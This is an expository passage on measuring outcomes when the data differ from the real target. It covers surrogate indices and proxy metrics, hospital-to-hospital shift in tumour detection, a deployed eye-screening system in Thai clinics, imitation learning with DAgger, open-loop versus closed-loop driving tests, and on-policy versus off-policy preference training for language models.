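So far the cases count against proxies, but the outcome a company really cares about may take a year to arrive and vary so much between people that the test shows nothing. Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang (2019) proposed a method for such cases, the *surrogate index*. It has three steps:

1. In past records that contain both, fit a model that predicts the long-term outcome from several short-term ones.
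2. Run the new experiment, and use that model to predict the long-term outcome of everyone in it.
3. Compare the average prediction in the two groups.

Suppose a streaming service knows from its records that 80 per cent of subscribers who watch at least five hours in their first month renew after a year, and 40 per cent of the others do. A new home page raises the share who watch that much from 50 to 60 per cent. The index predicts that the renewal rate will rise from 60 to 64 per cent.

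With 1,000 subscribers in each group, the standard error of this estimate (its typical error from chance) is about 0.9 points, if the two renewal rates are well established. If the company instead waits a year and counts renewals, the standard error is about 2.2 points. The direct count is noisier because it includes all the chance events that led people to renew or leave, while the index includes only the variation in renewal associated with viewing. An effect of 4 points would be easy to detect with the index but could easily be missed in the direct count.

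Athey and her co-authors tested the method on a job-training program in California that had assigned welfare recipients at random. They could estimate the program's effect on average employment over nine years from employment in the first six quarters. The standard error was 35 per cent lower than that of the direct estimate, a reduction that would otherwise require more than twice as many participants. They could check how many quarters were enough because the nine years had already passed, but anyone using the method on a new program has to decide that in advance.

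### When the surrogate assumption fails

The method requires the treatment to affect the long-term outcome only through the short-term ones. This means that once we know someone's short-term results, knowing their treatment group must not help predict their long-term outcome.

Suppose the streaming service had raised viewing by playing the next episode automatically, and the extra 10 per cent of subscribers had merely left the television on. They would still renew at the old rate of 40 per cent, so the true effect would be zero, although the index would again predict a rise of 4 points. The company could see the failure in its data a year later, because only 73 per cent of subscribers who had the new feature and watched at least five hours would have renewed, instead of 80 per cent.

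In medicine, some drugs have improved a proxy for patients' health but killed patients in another way. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are associated with a higher risk of death, so doctors used to prescribe drugs that suppress them. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which reported in 1989, enrolled only patients whose irregular heartbeats the drugs suppressed. Over an average of ten months, 7.7 per cent of the patients taking either of two of these drugs died, compared with 3.0 per cent of those taking a placebo.

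Adding short-term outcomes makes the assumption more plausible because they cover more of the routes to the long-term outcome. If its index had included searches and titles finished, the streaming service would probably have detected the idle televisions. Athey and her co-authors also derive bounds on the error when the assumption is only roughly true.

The surrogate index also relies on short-term and long-term outcomes being related in the same way in the old records and the new experiment. A recession could break the link between early and later employment, and a new competitor could break the link between viewing and renewal. The surrogate index is a model, so distribution shift can make it less accurate, as it can any other model.

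### Choosing a proxy from past experiments

A company that runs many experiments can check which short-term metrics moved in the same direction as the long-term one in past tests. *Powerful A/B-Testing Metrics and Where to Find Them* (2024), based on work at the Indian social media company ShareChat, recommends using past A/B tests in this way to judge metrics as well as products, for example by how readily each metric detects a real effect.

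The measured effects of past changes on clicks and on how long users stay would be correlated across experiments even if no change had affected either. By luck, some test groups contain more keen users than others, and keen users both click more and stay longer. Nilesh Tripuraneni and colleagues at Google (2023) therefore estimate how much of the variation is noise, remove it, and build the proxy from the remaining relationship between the true effects.

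They also found that the best proxy depends on the size of the experiment. Take two proxies whose true effects vary equally from one experiment to the next. For proxy A, the true effects have a correlation of 0.9 with those on the long-term outcome, and for proxy B the correlation is 0.6. In a small experiment, A's measurement noise has four times the variance of its true effects, and B's noise has a tenth. What matters for the decision is how well the measured effect tracks the true long-term one:

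correlation in practice = true correlation × √(variance of true effects / (variance of true effects + variance of noise))

This gives 0.9 × √(1/5) = 0.40 for A and 0.6 × √(1/1.1) = 0.57 for B, so the team should use B. With twenty times as many users, the noise variances fall to a twentieth of their size. The figures become 0.82 and 0.60, so A is better. The metric closer to the real objective is the better choice only when there is enough data to measure it. The best combination of the two also gives more weight to A as the experiment grows.

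### Checking proxies at Meta

A proxy that tracks the outcome can still give a wrong estimate of it. *proxymate* (Darmon, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) describes a software package that Meta uses to find and correct such errors. The package checks whether the people with known outcomes resemble the whole population, whether the proxy is accurate for individuals, whether it gives the right total or average, and whether its relationship to the outcome is stable across experiments, places or periods. The paper's figures are slightly altered to protect confidential data.

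In one of its cases, a financial risk team wanted to measure how changes affect revenue after accounting for customers who don't pay, which takes more than 60 days. As a proxy, the team used a model's immediate prediction of the final result. The model was poor at predicting individual customers, but across 27 comparisons from 22 past experiments, its estimated effects fitted the true ones well (R² = 0.82), with a slope close to 1. It got the direction right in 23 of the comparisons. Its predictions of the exact size were much less reliable, so the team uses the proxy to decide whether to go ahead and waits for the final figures when it needs the size. The proxy now supports about 300 experiments a year.

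A proxy's errors about individual customers matter less than errors that differ between the two groups in a test. Large random errors mostly cancel in an average over many customers, but a small error that the new version causes, like the idle televisions, remains however many people are in the test.

Another team wanted to estimate how common scams were on a messaging platform. Experts had reviewed about 42,000 accounts, mostly from a queue of suspicious ones, and judged 31.9 per cent to be scams. When the team weighted the sample to resemble the platform's other accounts, the estimate fell to 3.0 per cent. This estimate is uncertain too, because a few accounts carried most of the weight.

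The team considered a larger human review and two classifiers built on language models as proxies, but rejected all three. They did well on the queue, but after weighting they caught only 17 to 32 per cent of scams. A standard correction takes the proxy's estimate for everyone and subtracts the proxy's average error in the expert-reviewed sample. This lowered the human review's estimate from 13.9 to 10.7 per cent, which was still more than three times the weighted figure because the correction assumes that the expert-reviewed sample represents the platform.

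Correcting a proxy that needs no correction also does harm. Darmon and colleagues prove that it increases the average squared error, because the correction comes from a limited sample and adds that sample's noise. They consider the results of their checks across experiments unreliable with fewer than five past experiments or settings, and usually stable with ten or more. A company launching its first product has no such record, and can only build one by continuing to measure the slow outcome after each launch.

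## How much is lost when data come from another setting?

Ng doesn't say how much accuracy the app lost in his story about the cat detector. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, measured such losses on ten datasets whose training and test examples come from different places, times or people. The datasets include wildlife photos, satellite images, product reviews and computer code. The models are old, but the experiments isolate the effect of where the data came from better than most later work does.

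### Tumour slides from five hospitals

One of the ten datasets, Camelyon17, contains pictures of lymph node tissue from breast cancer patients at five Dutch hospitals. Pathologists had marked the tumours on 50 slides, ten from each hospital. Koh and colleagues cut the slides into about 456,000 small squares. The model has to predict whether the centre of a square contains any tumour. This is true of half the squares, so guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy.

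Researchers trained a neural network on squares cut from three hospitals' slides, used a fourth hospital to choose settings and decide when to stop training, and tested the network on a fifth. Hospitals stain and scan their slides slightly differently, and the researchers chose the fifth because its slides looked the most distinctive. Over ten training runs, accuracy averaged 93.2 per cent on held-back squares from the training hospitals, 84.9 per cent at the fourth hospital and 70.3 per cent at the fifth. Someone who saw only the first figure would expect about 7 errors in every 100 squares, but the network made about 30 at the fifth hospital. The first figure is probably also slightly too high, because the held-back squares came from the same slides as the training squares.

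To check whether the fifth hospital's slides were simply harder to read, Koh and colleagues moved one of its ten slides into the training set and tested on the other nine. Accuracy rose from 71.0 to 82.9 per cent, although the added slide supplied only about 5,000 squares, less than 2 per cent of the training data. Accuracy varied a lot between runs, so the true gain could be several points larger or smaller, but it is too large to be due to chance.

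### Telling a shift from a hard test

Koh and colleagues ran the same kind of check on four other datasets. They trained one model on data from elsewhere and another on a mix that included data from the test setting, then tested both on examples from the test setting.

| Task | Measure | Trained on data from elsewhere | Trained on a mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify how a lab treated cells, in new batches | Accuracy | 29.9% | 39.8% |
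| Find heads of wheat in photos from new countries | Accuracy | 49.6% | 63.3% |
| Classify land use in later satellite images | Accuracy in the worst region | 32.3% | 48.6% |
| Estimate wealth in new countries from satellite images | Correlation with surveys | 0.45 | 0.60 |

The more common check compares one model's scores on old and new data, and it can overstate or understate the loss. For the cell images, it would have shown a fall from 35.9 to 29.9 per cent, which is smaller than the real loss because the new batches contained more of the easier cells.

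These losses are larger than a typical team should expect, because Koh and colleagues kept only datasets with a large drop. In others they looked at, models that rate Amazon and Yelp reviews often lost little when the product category or the year changed. In records of police stops in New York, a model that predicted whether a person had a weapon did much worse for some racial groups and places than others, but training it only on data from those groups or places didn't help. Their records seem to be noisier, possibly because of biased policing. Training on local data therefore may not help a model that does badly in a setting.

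The researchers also tried three training methods meant to make models less sensitive to such differences. On the tumour slides, all three gave lower average accuracy at the fifth hospital than ordinary training did. The only clear success was on online comments, where the problem was that some groups were present in the training data but rare.

### What newer models achieve

A network trained from scratch on data from the three hospitals does little better today. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) repeated the training procedure and got 96.6 per cent on held-out squares from the training hospitals, but 78.7 and 67.3 per cent at the other two hospitals.

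Pretraining changes how much is lost. A pretrained model has learned from a very large collection of other data, in this case as many as 3.1 million slides, before it is used for the task. *PRISM* (Koyun, 2026) compared eight such models on the same five hospitals. Koyun left each model unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on top, using 14,000 squares from one hospital, then tested it on each of the other four. Over all 20 pairs of hospitals, the average AUC ranged from 0.885 for CLIP, a general model of pictures and text, to 0.996 for Virchow2, a model built for pathology.

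AUC and accuracy are different measures, so these results can't be compared directly with the 70.3 per cent. A model can score nearly every tumour square above nearly every healthy one and still make many errors if its cut-off is wrong for the new hospital. But an AUC of 0.996 is so close to the maximum of 1 that the change of hospital can have lowered it very little, even though the classifier had seen labels from only one hospital instead of three. For this task, broad pretraining seems to have removed most of the gap. *Aligning Cellular Sheaves with Classifier Attention for Interpretable Weakly-Supervised Pathology Localization* (2026) also reports no measurable loss when a model trained on an earlier set of slides located tumours in 44 slides from other centres.

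Pathology models still pick up which hospital a slide came from. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) found that the internal features of ten such models predicted the hospital more accurately than the type of tissue or cancer. Classifiers built on those features tended to confuse different cancers from the same hospital. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a later test of 20 models found that those with more pretraining data were usually less sensitive to the hospital. But none was fully robust, and correcting the colours and features didn't eliminate the losses.

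Detecting a tumour is also one of the easier tasks in slide analysis. *Beyond Diagnostic Performance* (2025) tested three widely used pathology models on predicting cancer subtypes, gene mutations and patients' survival from whole slides, and the models performed worse when the test data came from a different setting.

### Eye screening in Thai clinics

In all these experiments, the model receives a usable picture. Google's eye-screening system in Thailand shows what can happen when it doesn't. Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, and Thailand has about 200 retina specialists for roughly 4.5 million people with diabetes. Nurses at local clinics photograph patients' eyes and send the photos to a specialist, who may take a week or two to reply about normal-looking ones. Google had built a model that could read such photos immediately and was very accurate in the laboratory.

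For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics. Google had trained the model on high-quality scans and designed it to reject any photo below a certain quality. The nurses screened dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of their photos. Patients whose photos were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even if the nurse saw no sign of disease. The system also had to upload each photo over a slow connection. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic could screen only ten in the first two hours.

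Rejecting bad photos is a reasonable safeguard, but an accuracy figure that covers only the accepted photos doesn't show what share of all photos get a correct answer. If a clinic takes 100 photos, and the system rejects 21 and is right on 95 per cent of the others, only about 75 photos get a correct answer.

*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports a trial that followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai sites between December 2018 and March 2020, with specialists checking every image as a precaution. The system was 94.7 per cent accurate at identifying disease that threatens sight. The model therefore seems to have remained accurate in the clinics, and much of the trouble was in getting good photos. The clinics referred 31.5 per cent of the patients, some because of disease and others because of poor eyesight or an unreadable photo. Retinal Physician's *AI screening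 for diabetic retinopathy*, a review of such systems, reports that between 8 and 39 per cent of photos were rejected in Thailand.

A range that wide suggests that better lighting or more time per patient could recover a good part of the loss without changing the model. Regulators would not necessarily have caught the problem. *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, an article in MIT Technology Review, noted that approval rules in America and Europe focused on accuracy and did not explicitly require better outcomes for patients.

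### A little local data or a lot from elsewhere?

Suppose a delivery firm expands to a new city and wants to know the average delivery time there. Delivery times have a standard deviation of 10 minutes, and the average in the firm's old city is 2 minutes shorter. Even unlimited records from the old city would give an estimate that is 2 minutes off, a squared error of 4. The average of n deliveries in the new city has an expected squared error of 100/n, which is also 4 when n is 25. So 25 local deliveries give an estimate at least as accurate, by this measure, as any number of deliveries from the old city.

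Using both averages is better still. With 25 local deliveries, the point halfway between them has an expected squared error of 2. But simply pooling the records can be worse than using the local ones alone. With 100 local deliveries and 10,000 old ones, the pooled average has an expected squared error of about 3.9, compared with 1.0 for the local average. Giving the local average 80 per cent of the weight reduces the error to 0.8. The best weight depends on how different the cities are, which the firm needs local data to find out.

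The tumour experiment fits this pattern, since adding one local slide to 30 others recovered about half of the difference between the training hospitals and the fifth. It doesn't show that the other 30 slides were unnecessary, because Koh and colleagues had too few slides from the fifth hospital for a fair comparison and never trained on those alone. Their result supports Ng's advice to add the users' pictures to the website pictures instead of replacing them. Unlike the delivery firm's average, a neural network can also learn that the two sources look different and treat them differently.

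In part of Koyun's study, outside data worsened *calibration*, which is how well predicted probabilities match what happens. If a model gives each square in a group a 90 per cent chance of containing tumour and only half of them do, the gap between prediction and outcome is 40 percentage points. Koyun varied the number of labelled examples from the source. When only the hospital changed, adding examples widened the average gap in just 10 of the 160 combinations of a model with a pair of hospitals.

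Koyun also tried pairs of tasks in which the labels meant different things. For example, one classifier was trained to distinguish two kinds of bowel polyp, then tested on finding tumours in lymph nodes. Extra labels widened the gap in 28 of 32 such combinations. For the model UNI, the gap grew from 22.5 to 43.9 points. The AUC on these pairs was close to 0.5, so the extra labels seem mainly to have made a classifier that was near chance more confident.

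In Koyun's experiments, extra outside labels usually hurt calibration when the AUC in the new setting was below about 0.85, and usually helped when it was higher. CLIP, the weakest model, accounted for eight of the ten hospital cases in which the extra labels hurt. The 0.85 threshold probably won't apply elsewhere, but a team with even a small local test set can check whether its model gets better or worse as it adds outside data.

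The quantity of outside data also matters less than whether they contain the pattern the task needs. *A Controlled Counterexample to Strong Proxy-Based Explanations of OOD Performance* (Li, 2026) compared models pretrained on two artificial datasets. The first had a very regular background, but only 10 per cent of its examples contained the clue to the right answer. The second had a less regular background, and 95 per cent of its examples contained the clue. In all three runs, the model pretrained on the first dataset scored higher on a general measure of how well a model had learned its data. In two of those runs, however, the model pretrained on the second did better once the background changed. This proves that such a score can be misleading, but not that it often is.

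### When the convenient test set picks the right model

A team without local data could still choose well if the model that scored best on held-out examples from its training source were also the best in the setting of use. The strongest evidence that this often happens comes from *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), in which Miller, Taori and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from simple classical methods to large neural networks. They tested each model on held-out examples from its training source and on examples from a different source.

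When models' accuracy in the new setting was plotted against their accuracy in the original one, on scales stretched near 0 and 100 per cent, the models usually fell close to a straight line. The line explained more than 99 per cent of the variation for several remakes of standard picture datasets and 98 per cent for satellite images from later years. For photos from new wildlife cameras, it explained 88 per cent among pretrained models and 54 per cent among those trained from scratch. Training a model for longer or on more data from the original setting moved it further up the same line, so this training also improved results in the new setting.

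A team can use the line to work out which model is better, but a model's accuracy can still be much lower in the new setting than in the old one. The stretched scale converts an accuracy into a position on a bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0, 84.1 per cent becomes 1 and 97.7 per cent becomes 2. Suppose the line passes through 0 with a slope of 0.7, a value Miller and colleagues use in a simulation. A model with 84.1 per cent accuracy on the convenient test moves from 1 to 0.7, which is 75.8 per cent accuracy in the new setting. A model with 97.7 per cent moves from 2 to 1.4, or 91.9 per cent. The second model is better in both settings, so a team using the convenient test would choose the right one. But that model's error rate more than triples, from 2.3 to 8.1 per cent, which matters if the team has to decide whether the model is good enough to launch, or how many of its answers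 a person should check.

A few labelled examples from the new setting are enough to roughly estimate a model's accuracy there. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) proposes a method that needs no labels from the new setting, based on how often pairs of models agree. When models' accuracy in the new setting is linearly related to their accuracy in the original one, their agreement tends to follow nearly the same line. A team can therefore fit the line using unlabelled examples, then use it to estimate a model's accuracy in the new setting from its accuracy in the original one.

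Miller and colleagues offer a partial explanation for the pattern. In their mathematical model, the shift brings the two classes closer together or makes them noisier, and also moves them in a random direction. When the data have very many dimensions, a random direction almost never affects a model trained without information about it, so every model loses accuracy according to the same rule. This explanation no longer holds if the shift changes the shape of the variation in the data. Adding plain random noise to pictures gave a poor linear fit (R² = 0.44), but adding noise that varied in the same way as the pictures gave a good one (R² = 0.93).

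Camelyon17 is the most worrying exception. Models with 95 per cent accuracy at the training hospitals had anywhere from about 50 per cent, no better than guessing, to 95 per cent at the new one. Evidently many different rules fit the training hospitals equally well, just as the simulated mouse could learn to go to the cheese or to the corner. In WILDS, choosing models by their scores on data from a separate source, such as a hospital used for neither training nor the final test, worked at least as well as choosing them by scores on data like the training data. Earlier tests on datasets with fewer and more dissimilar sources had found the opposite, so this method isn't dependable.

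A model that is more accurate on data like its training data can be less accurate in another setting. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can happen when some training labels are wrong and the inputs contain many irrelevant features. A model can memorise the wrong labels by relying on those features, which may do little harm on similar data but can cause many errors where those features behave differently.

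Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal*, tested how well validation data from the training range can be used to choose between models in biology. For each task, they repeatedly trained 48 networks with different settings and compared their ranking on the validation data with their ranking on data from the intended use. When the task was predicting properties of new kinds of molecule, the rankings agreed fairly well, with correlations between 0.44 and 0.77. The correlation was 0.72 even on a split they had designed to make validation fail.

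On a protein task called Hydrophobic Core, the correlation was −0.10. The model chosen using validation data had a mean squared error of 22.92, while the best of the 48 models had 20.58. The chosen model ranked new proteins by how well they work barely better than a model picked at random (the correlations with the true order were 0.320 and 0.312). The best model was typically four times as wide as the chosen one and trained with about twice the step size. Nagarsekar and colleagues also tried choosing models by mathematical properties of the trained networks, but this didn't reliably help and sometimes made results worse. More validation data of the same kind wouldn't have helped, because even the best protein in the training range worked less well than every protein in the test set.

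## Why train a model on the situations its own behaviour creates?

A driving model's steering affects what its camera sees next, whereas a tumour detector's mistake on one slide doesn't change the next slide. If the driving model steers slightly too far left, it has to choose its next action from near the edge of the lane. A model trained on recordings of a good driver has seen few images from there, because good drivers seldom drift that far. It is therefore more likely to make another mistake, which takes the car even further from anything in the recordings.

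The mix of situations a car encounters depends on who is driving, and after launch a self-driving model is the driver. A team can therefore record a perfect driver on the right roads in the right weather and still have the wrong data.

### How mistakes add up

In *imitation learning*, a model learns to copy an expert's recorded actions. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the harm from the model's mistakes can grow with the square of the task's length.

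Suppose a task takes 100 steps, and the model's action differs from the expert's in 1 per cent of the situations, or *states*, that the expert meets. Along the expert's route, the model makes an average of one mistake per run (100 × 0.01). But a mistake can take the model into unfamiliar states where every remaining step goes wrong too, so one mistake can lead to as many as 100 wrong steps. The average number of wrong steps per run is therefore at most 1 × 100 = 100. With T steps and an error rate of ε, the bound is Tε × T = T²ε.

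If a model always makes the wrong first move in a 100-step task but would copy the expert perfectly in the other 99 states, its error rate on the expert's data is exactly 0.01, yet it may fail the entire task. If it instead has a 1% chance of a mistake at each step and never recovers from one, about 37 of the 100 steps go wrong on average. The same model would get about 0.5 steps wrong in a 10-step task and 2 in a 20-step task, so doubling the length of a short task roughly quadruples the number of wrong steps.

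The bound is much lower if the error rate of 0.01 holds in the states that the model itself reaches. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proves this by handing over control one step at a time. The model takes the first t steps of a run and the expert takes the rest, so raising t from 0 to 100 moves the whole run from the expert to the model. Each increase of one gives the model one more action, in a state that it has reached by itself. That action differs from the expert's with an average probability of 0.01. A different action adds at most some number u to the cost, because the expert takes every later step. Together, the 100 changes add at most 100 × 0.01 × u = u on average.

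If the expert can correct a mistake immediately, u is about 1, so the bound is 1 instead of 100. If recovery takes five penalised steps, the bound is 5. If the mistake sends the car over a cliff, even the expert can't recover, so u may be close to 100 and the advantage disappears. An error rate of 0.01 may also be harder to reach in the model's own states, which can be stranger than the expert's.

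Both bounds describe the worst case. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, the share of possible reward that plain imitators lost was no larger on long runs than on short ones. The loss from copying recordings therefore depends on how easily the system recovers from small mistakes.

### Correcting the model where it goes

To get an expert's answers in the states a model reaches, Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

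1. The expert performs the task, and the team trains a first model on the recorded states and actions.
2. The model performs the task, and the team records the states it reaches.
3. The expert labels each of those states with the action it would have taken there.
4. The team adds these examples to all the earlier ones and trains a new model on the whole collection.
5. The team repeats steps 2 to 4 for several rounds, then keeps the version that does best in validation.

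In the early rounds, the team can let the expert take some of the steps, so that a poor first model doesn't fill the training data with states that later models will never reach.

Ross and colleagues tried this on a racing game where a badly steered kart falls off a floating track. Extra laps by the human expert didn't improve a model trained only to imitate those laps, because they were nearly all alike and contained few recoveries from mistakes. DAgger collected about one lap of data per round, and after 15 rounds its model never fell off.

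In Super Mario Bros., the plain imitator often got stuck against obstacles. The expert, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so its recordings never showed how to escape one at close range. DAgger's early models also got stuck, but the expert labelled those moments, and later models learned from the labels how to get out.

DAgger needs an expert that can label the states a model has visited, and a place where the model can fail safely. Both are easy to get in a game, where a planning program can label the states and the model's failures do no harm. On a public road, a half-trained model is dangerous, and people may find it hard to tell from a still picture exactly how far they would have turned the wheel.

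### Testing drivers on recorded drives

The same problem affects testing. Developers of self-driving cars often give a model pictures from a recorded drive and measure how closely its steering or planned path matches the human driver's. They call this an *open-loop* test. In a *closed-loop* test, the model drives, usually in a simulator, and its actions affect the situations it faces next.

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained 45 models to steer in a simulator, then tested them both on recorded drives and by letting them drive. For the better half of the models, in a town and weather that the training data didn't include, the correlation between squared steering error on the recordings and the share of trips completed was only 0.39, ignoring the sign. Two models had similar errors on the recordings, but one completed most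 of its trips and the other crashed on every one, usually because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction. Their average errors could still be similar because a single large error in a turn barely changes the average.

The correlation rose to 0.54 when the recordings included moments when random noise pushed the car off course and the expert corrected it. It rose to 0.77 when the test also used cameras pointed 30 degrees to either side, which show the road roughly as it would look from a car facing the wrong way. Both changes test the model in situations away from the expert's route.

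A better error measure also helped. Codevilla and colleagues varied six design choices in two towns, which gave 12 chances to pick the best driver from a small group of models. Picking by squared error found the best driver 6 times, while picking by the number of errors that were large relative to the required turn found it 10 times.

It is less clear whether such off-route data improved the training. Adding noise raised the success rate in the unfamiliar town from 4 to 20 per cent for models trained with one camera, but lowered it from 8 to 4 per cent for those trained with three. Each figure comes from 25 trips, so these differences may be due to chance.

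Later work found the same weakness in the usual tests on recorded drives, known as open-loop tests. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, recount that the system with the best open-loop score in a 2023 planning competition drove poorly in simulation. They also cite a simple network that matched the best systems on a popular open-loop test using only the car's own speed and acceleration, with no data about the road.

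Wang and colleagues then compared published results for seven newer systems. The distance between the planned path and the human driver's path was a poor predictor of a system's driving score in a simulator. They report a rank correlation of −0.36, although the figures in their table give about −0.14, and either could easily be due to chance. The system with the smallest distance error had the second-worst driving score.

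A different kind of open-loop score agreed much more closely with the driving score in simulation. The NAVSIM benchmark checks a four-second plan for collisions, leaving the road and lack of progress, instead of measuring its distance from the human's path. Across eight systems, the rank correlation between the two scores was 0.90. The rankings differed most for SafeDrive, a very cautious system that ranked third on NAVSIM but fifth in simulation.

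Part of that disagreement comes from the metric, because the simulator's score penalises slow driving and NAVSIM has no equivalent penalty. The rest may come from small deviations that add up. A car that is slightly slow for four seconds loses very little on NAVSIM, but over a whole route the same slowness may make it miss a green light, wait through the red one and run out of time. The other cars in a recording also never react, so cutting in front of one can look safe even if a real driver would have had to brake.

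In *WorkIng* (2026), a benchmark of motorway roadworks, two planners had almost the same overall driving score in simulation, but one drove more aggressively and the other broke proportionally fewer rules. A replay can't show this trade-off, because the recording fixes how far the car gets.

Recorded tests are still useful for some purposes. *DriveE2E* (2025) defends them when the scenes are varied and difficult, noting that the model with the highest error on its recordings also drove worst. This suggests that recorded tests can screen out bad models, which is easier than ranking good ones. According to Wang and colleagues, researchers at Waymo found that as they scaled up a single family of models, lower error on recordings reliably went with fewer failures in simulation, but this didn't hold across different designs. A team enlarging one model can therefore rely on recordings more than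 a team choosing between designs.

Another approach extends the recordings. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) adds artificial views from positions off the recorded route, much as Codevilla and colleagues did with side cameras, and reports that its scores correlate strongly with results in a full simulator. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, treats even the better open-loop scores as "proxy evidence" and advises researchers to use at least one test of each kind. Nearly all of this evidence is based on comparisons with simulator results, and a simulator only approximates real driving.

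### When the steps are words

Language models also act in steps. They write text in small pieces called tokens, each about the length of a short word, and each new token depends on the text so far. That text is the model's state, and the model has written much of it.

In an early, small example, Ross and colleagues trained a model to read handwritten words one letter at a time. Reading each letter separately gave 82 per cent accuracy. Training it with the correct previous letter as an extra input raised this to 83.6 per cent, even though in use the model had only its own guess at that letter. DAgger, which trained it on its own guesses, reached 85.5 per cent. The gain was modest, probably because most of the input was still the picture of the current letter. When a chatbot writes a long answer, its own words make up far more of the input.

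*Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides training methods by who wrote the text the model learns from. In *off-policy* training, a model learns from text that its current version didn't write, such as answers by people, other models or its own older versions. In *on-policy* training, it writes answers itself and learns from feedback on them. Off-policy text can show the model good behaviour that it would rarely produce unaided, while on-policy text contains the mistakes it actually makes. For example, a model trained only on correct solutions has never had to continue a solution after making an error in it.

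*Distillation*, which trains a student model to imitate a stronger teacher model, can work either way. In the ordinary form, the teacher writes answers and the student learns to predict each token. In *on-policy distillation*, the student writes the answer, and the teacher computes how likely it would have been to write each token after the same preceding text. A common loss is:

loss = average over the student's tokens of (log of the student's probability − log of the teacher's probability)

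If the student gives a token a probability of 50 per cent and the teacher gives it 5 per cent, that token adds log 10, or about 2.3, to the sum. If both give it 50 per cent, it adds nothing. Training therefore makes the student less likely to produce tokens to which the teacher gives a low probability. This closely resembles DAgger with the teacher as the expert, except that the teacher can label every token automatically. As with DAgger, the labels help only if the teacher can continue well from the student's mistakes.

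### Preference training on a model's own answers

Teams often train language models on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO) does this without generating new answers during training. Write P for the probability that the model gives to an answer, and P₀ for the probability that a frozen copy of the starting model gives to it. Then:

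margin = β × [log(P/P₀) for the preferred answer − log(P/P₀) for the rejected answer]

loss = log(1 + e^(−margin))

At the start of training, the margin is 0 and the loss is 0.693. With β = 0.1, doubling the probability of the preferred answer and halving that of the rejected one lowers the loss to 0.626. But if the model would almost never write either answer, learning which is better may hardly change what it does write, which is the argument for building the pairs from the model's own answers.

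In *CROCO*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) tested this on EuroLLM-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters. They translated 20,000 English prompts into six other European languages. The model wrote 64 answers to each prompt in each language, and a reward model scored them by predicting how people would rate them. They used the highest-scoring answer as the preferred answer and one that scored well below average as the rejected answer. They then repeated the procedure with answers from aya-3B, a smaller model.

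The table gives the change in EuroLLM's average benchmark score, in points, after training on all seven languages together. The last two columns are for a simpler method, which trains the model to copy only the highest-scoring answer.

| Language | DPO, own answers | DPO, aya-3B's answers | Copying own best answers | Copying aya-3B's best answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish | +1.1 | +1.7 | +1.3 | −6.3 |
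| German | +1.2 | +0.5 | −0.9 | −3.4 |
| English | +0.3 | −0.4 | +0.2 | −6.0 |
| Spanish | +0.9 | +0.3 | −2.1 | −6.4 |
| French | +0.8 | +0.1 | −2.7 | −7.5 |
| Italian | −1.3 | −0.1 | +5.0 | −7.4 |
| Dutch | 0.0 | −0.7 | −0.9 | −10.3 |

With DPO, the model's own answers did better in five of the seven languages, but the average advantage was only about 0.2 points. When EuroLLM was trained by copying, its own best answers left its average unchanged, while aya-3B's best answers lowered it by 6.8 points.

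Zhang and colleagues conclude that the source of the answers matters, rather than their quality. Their experiment can't establish this, because aya-3B is a third of EuroLLM's size and probably wrote worse answers. Generating fresh answers throughout training is even more on-policy, but it didn't help. It left the score on the Danish tasks within 0.2 points of where it started, while training on the fixed set of the model's own answers raised it by about 0.6. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the model was learning the reward model's biases, but the fresh version also used 16 answers per prompt instead of 64, which could also explain the result.

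### When other models' answers work better

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, found that the better source of training answers depends on the model. They trained models with DPO on answers from UltraFeedback, a public collection, and separately on each model's own answers to the same prompts. In both cases, an automatic judge called PairRM chose the preferred answer. They measured the win rate, which is the share of test prompts on which a judge prefers the model's answer to a reference answer, corrected for length.

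| Model before this round of training | Win rate before | Change with UltraFeedback answers | Change with own answers | Own answers preferred to UltraFeedback's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 24.6% | +3.1 | +9.5 | 62% |
| Zephyr-7B | 8.1% | +12.7 | +5.6 | 40% |
| Zephyr-7B, after one round on UltraFeedback | 20.8% | +3.0 | +12.5 | 66% |
| Phi-2 | 5.8% | +0.2 | −1.6 | 23% |

The order made a big difference for Zephyr. Its win rate reached 19.2 per cent after two rounds on its own answers, and 33.3 per cent after a round on UltraFeedback followed by one on its own answers.

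Sun and colleagues explain this with two stages. A weak model first needs varied examples to learn what people prefer, and few of its own answers are good. A model that already writes fairly good answers benefits more from high-quality answers close to what it would write. They identify a model's stage by having PairRM compare its answers with the stored ones. If the model's answers win more than half the comparisons, the team should train on them.

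The last column of the table shows that this rule picked the better source in all four cases. But it failed for Zephyr after a first round of training on its own answers. Zephyr's answers then won 58 per cent of the comparisons, but UltraFeedback still helped more (+8.5 points, compared with +5.5).

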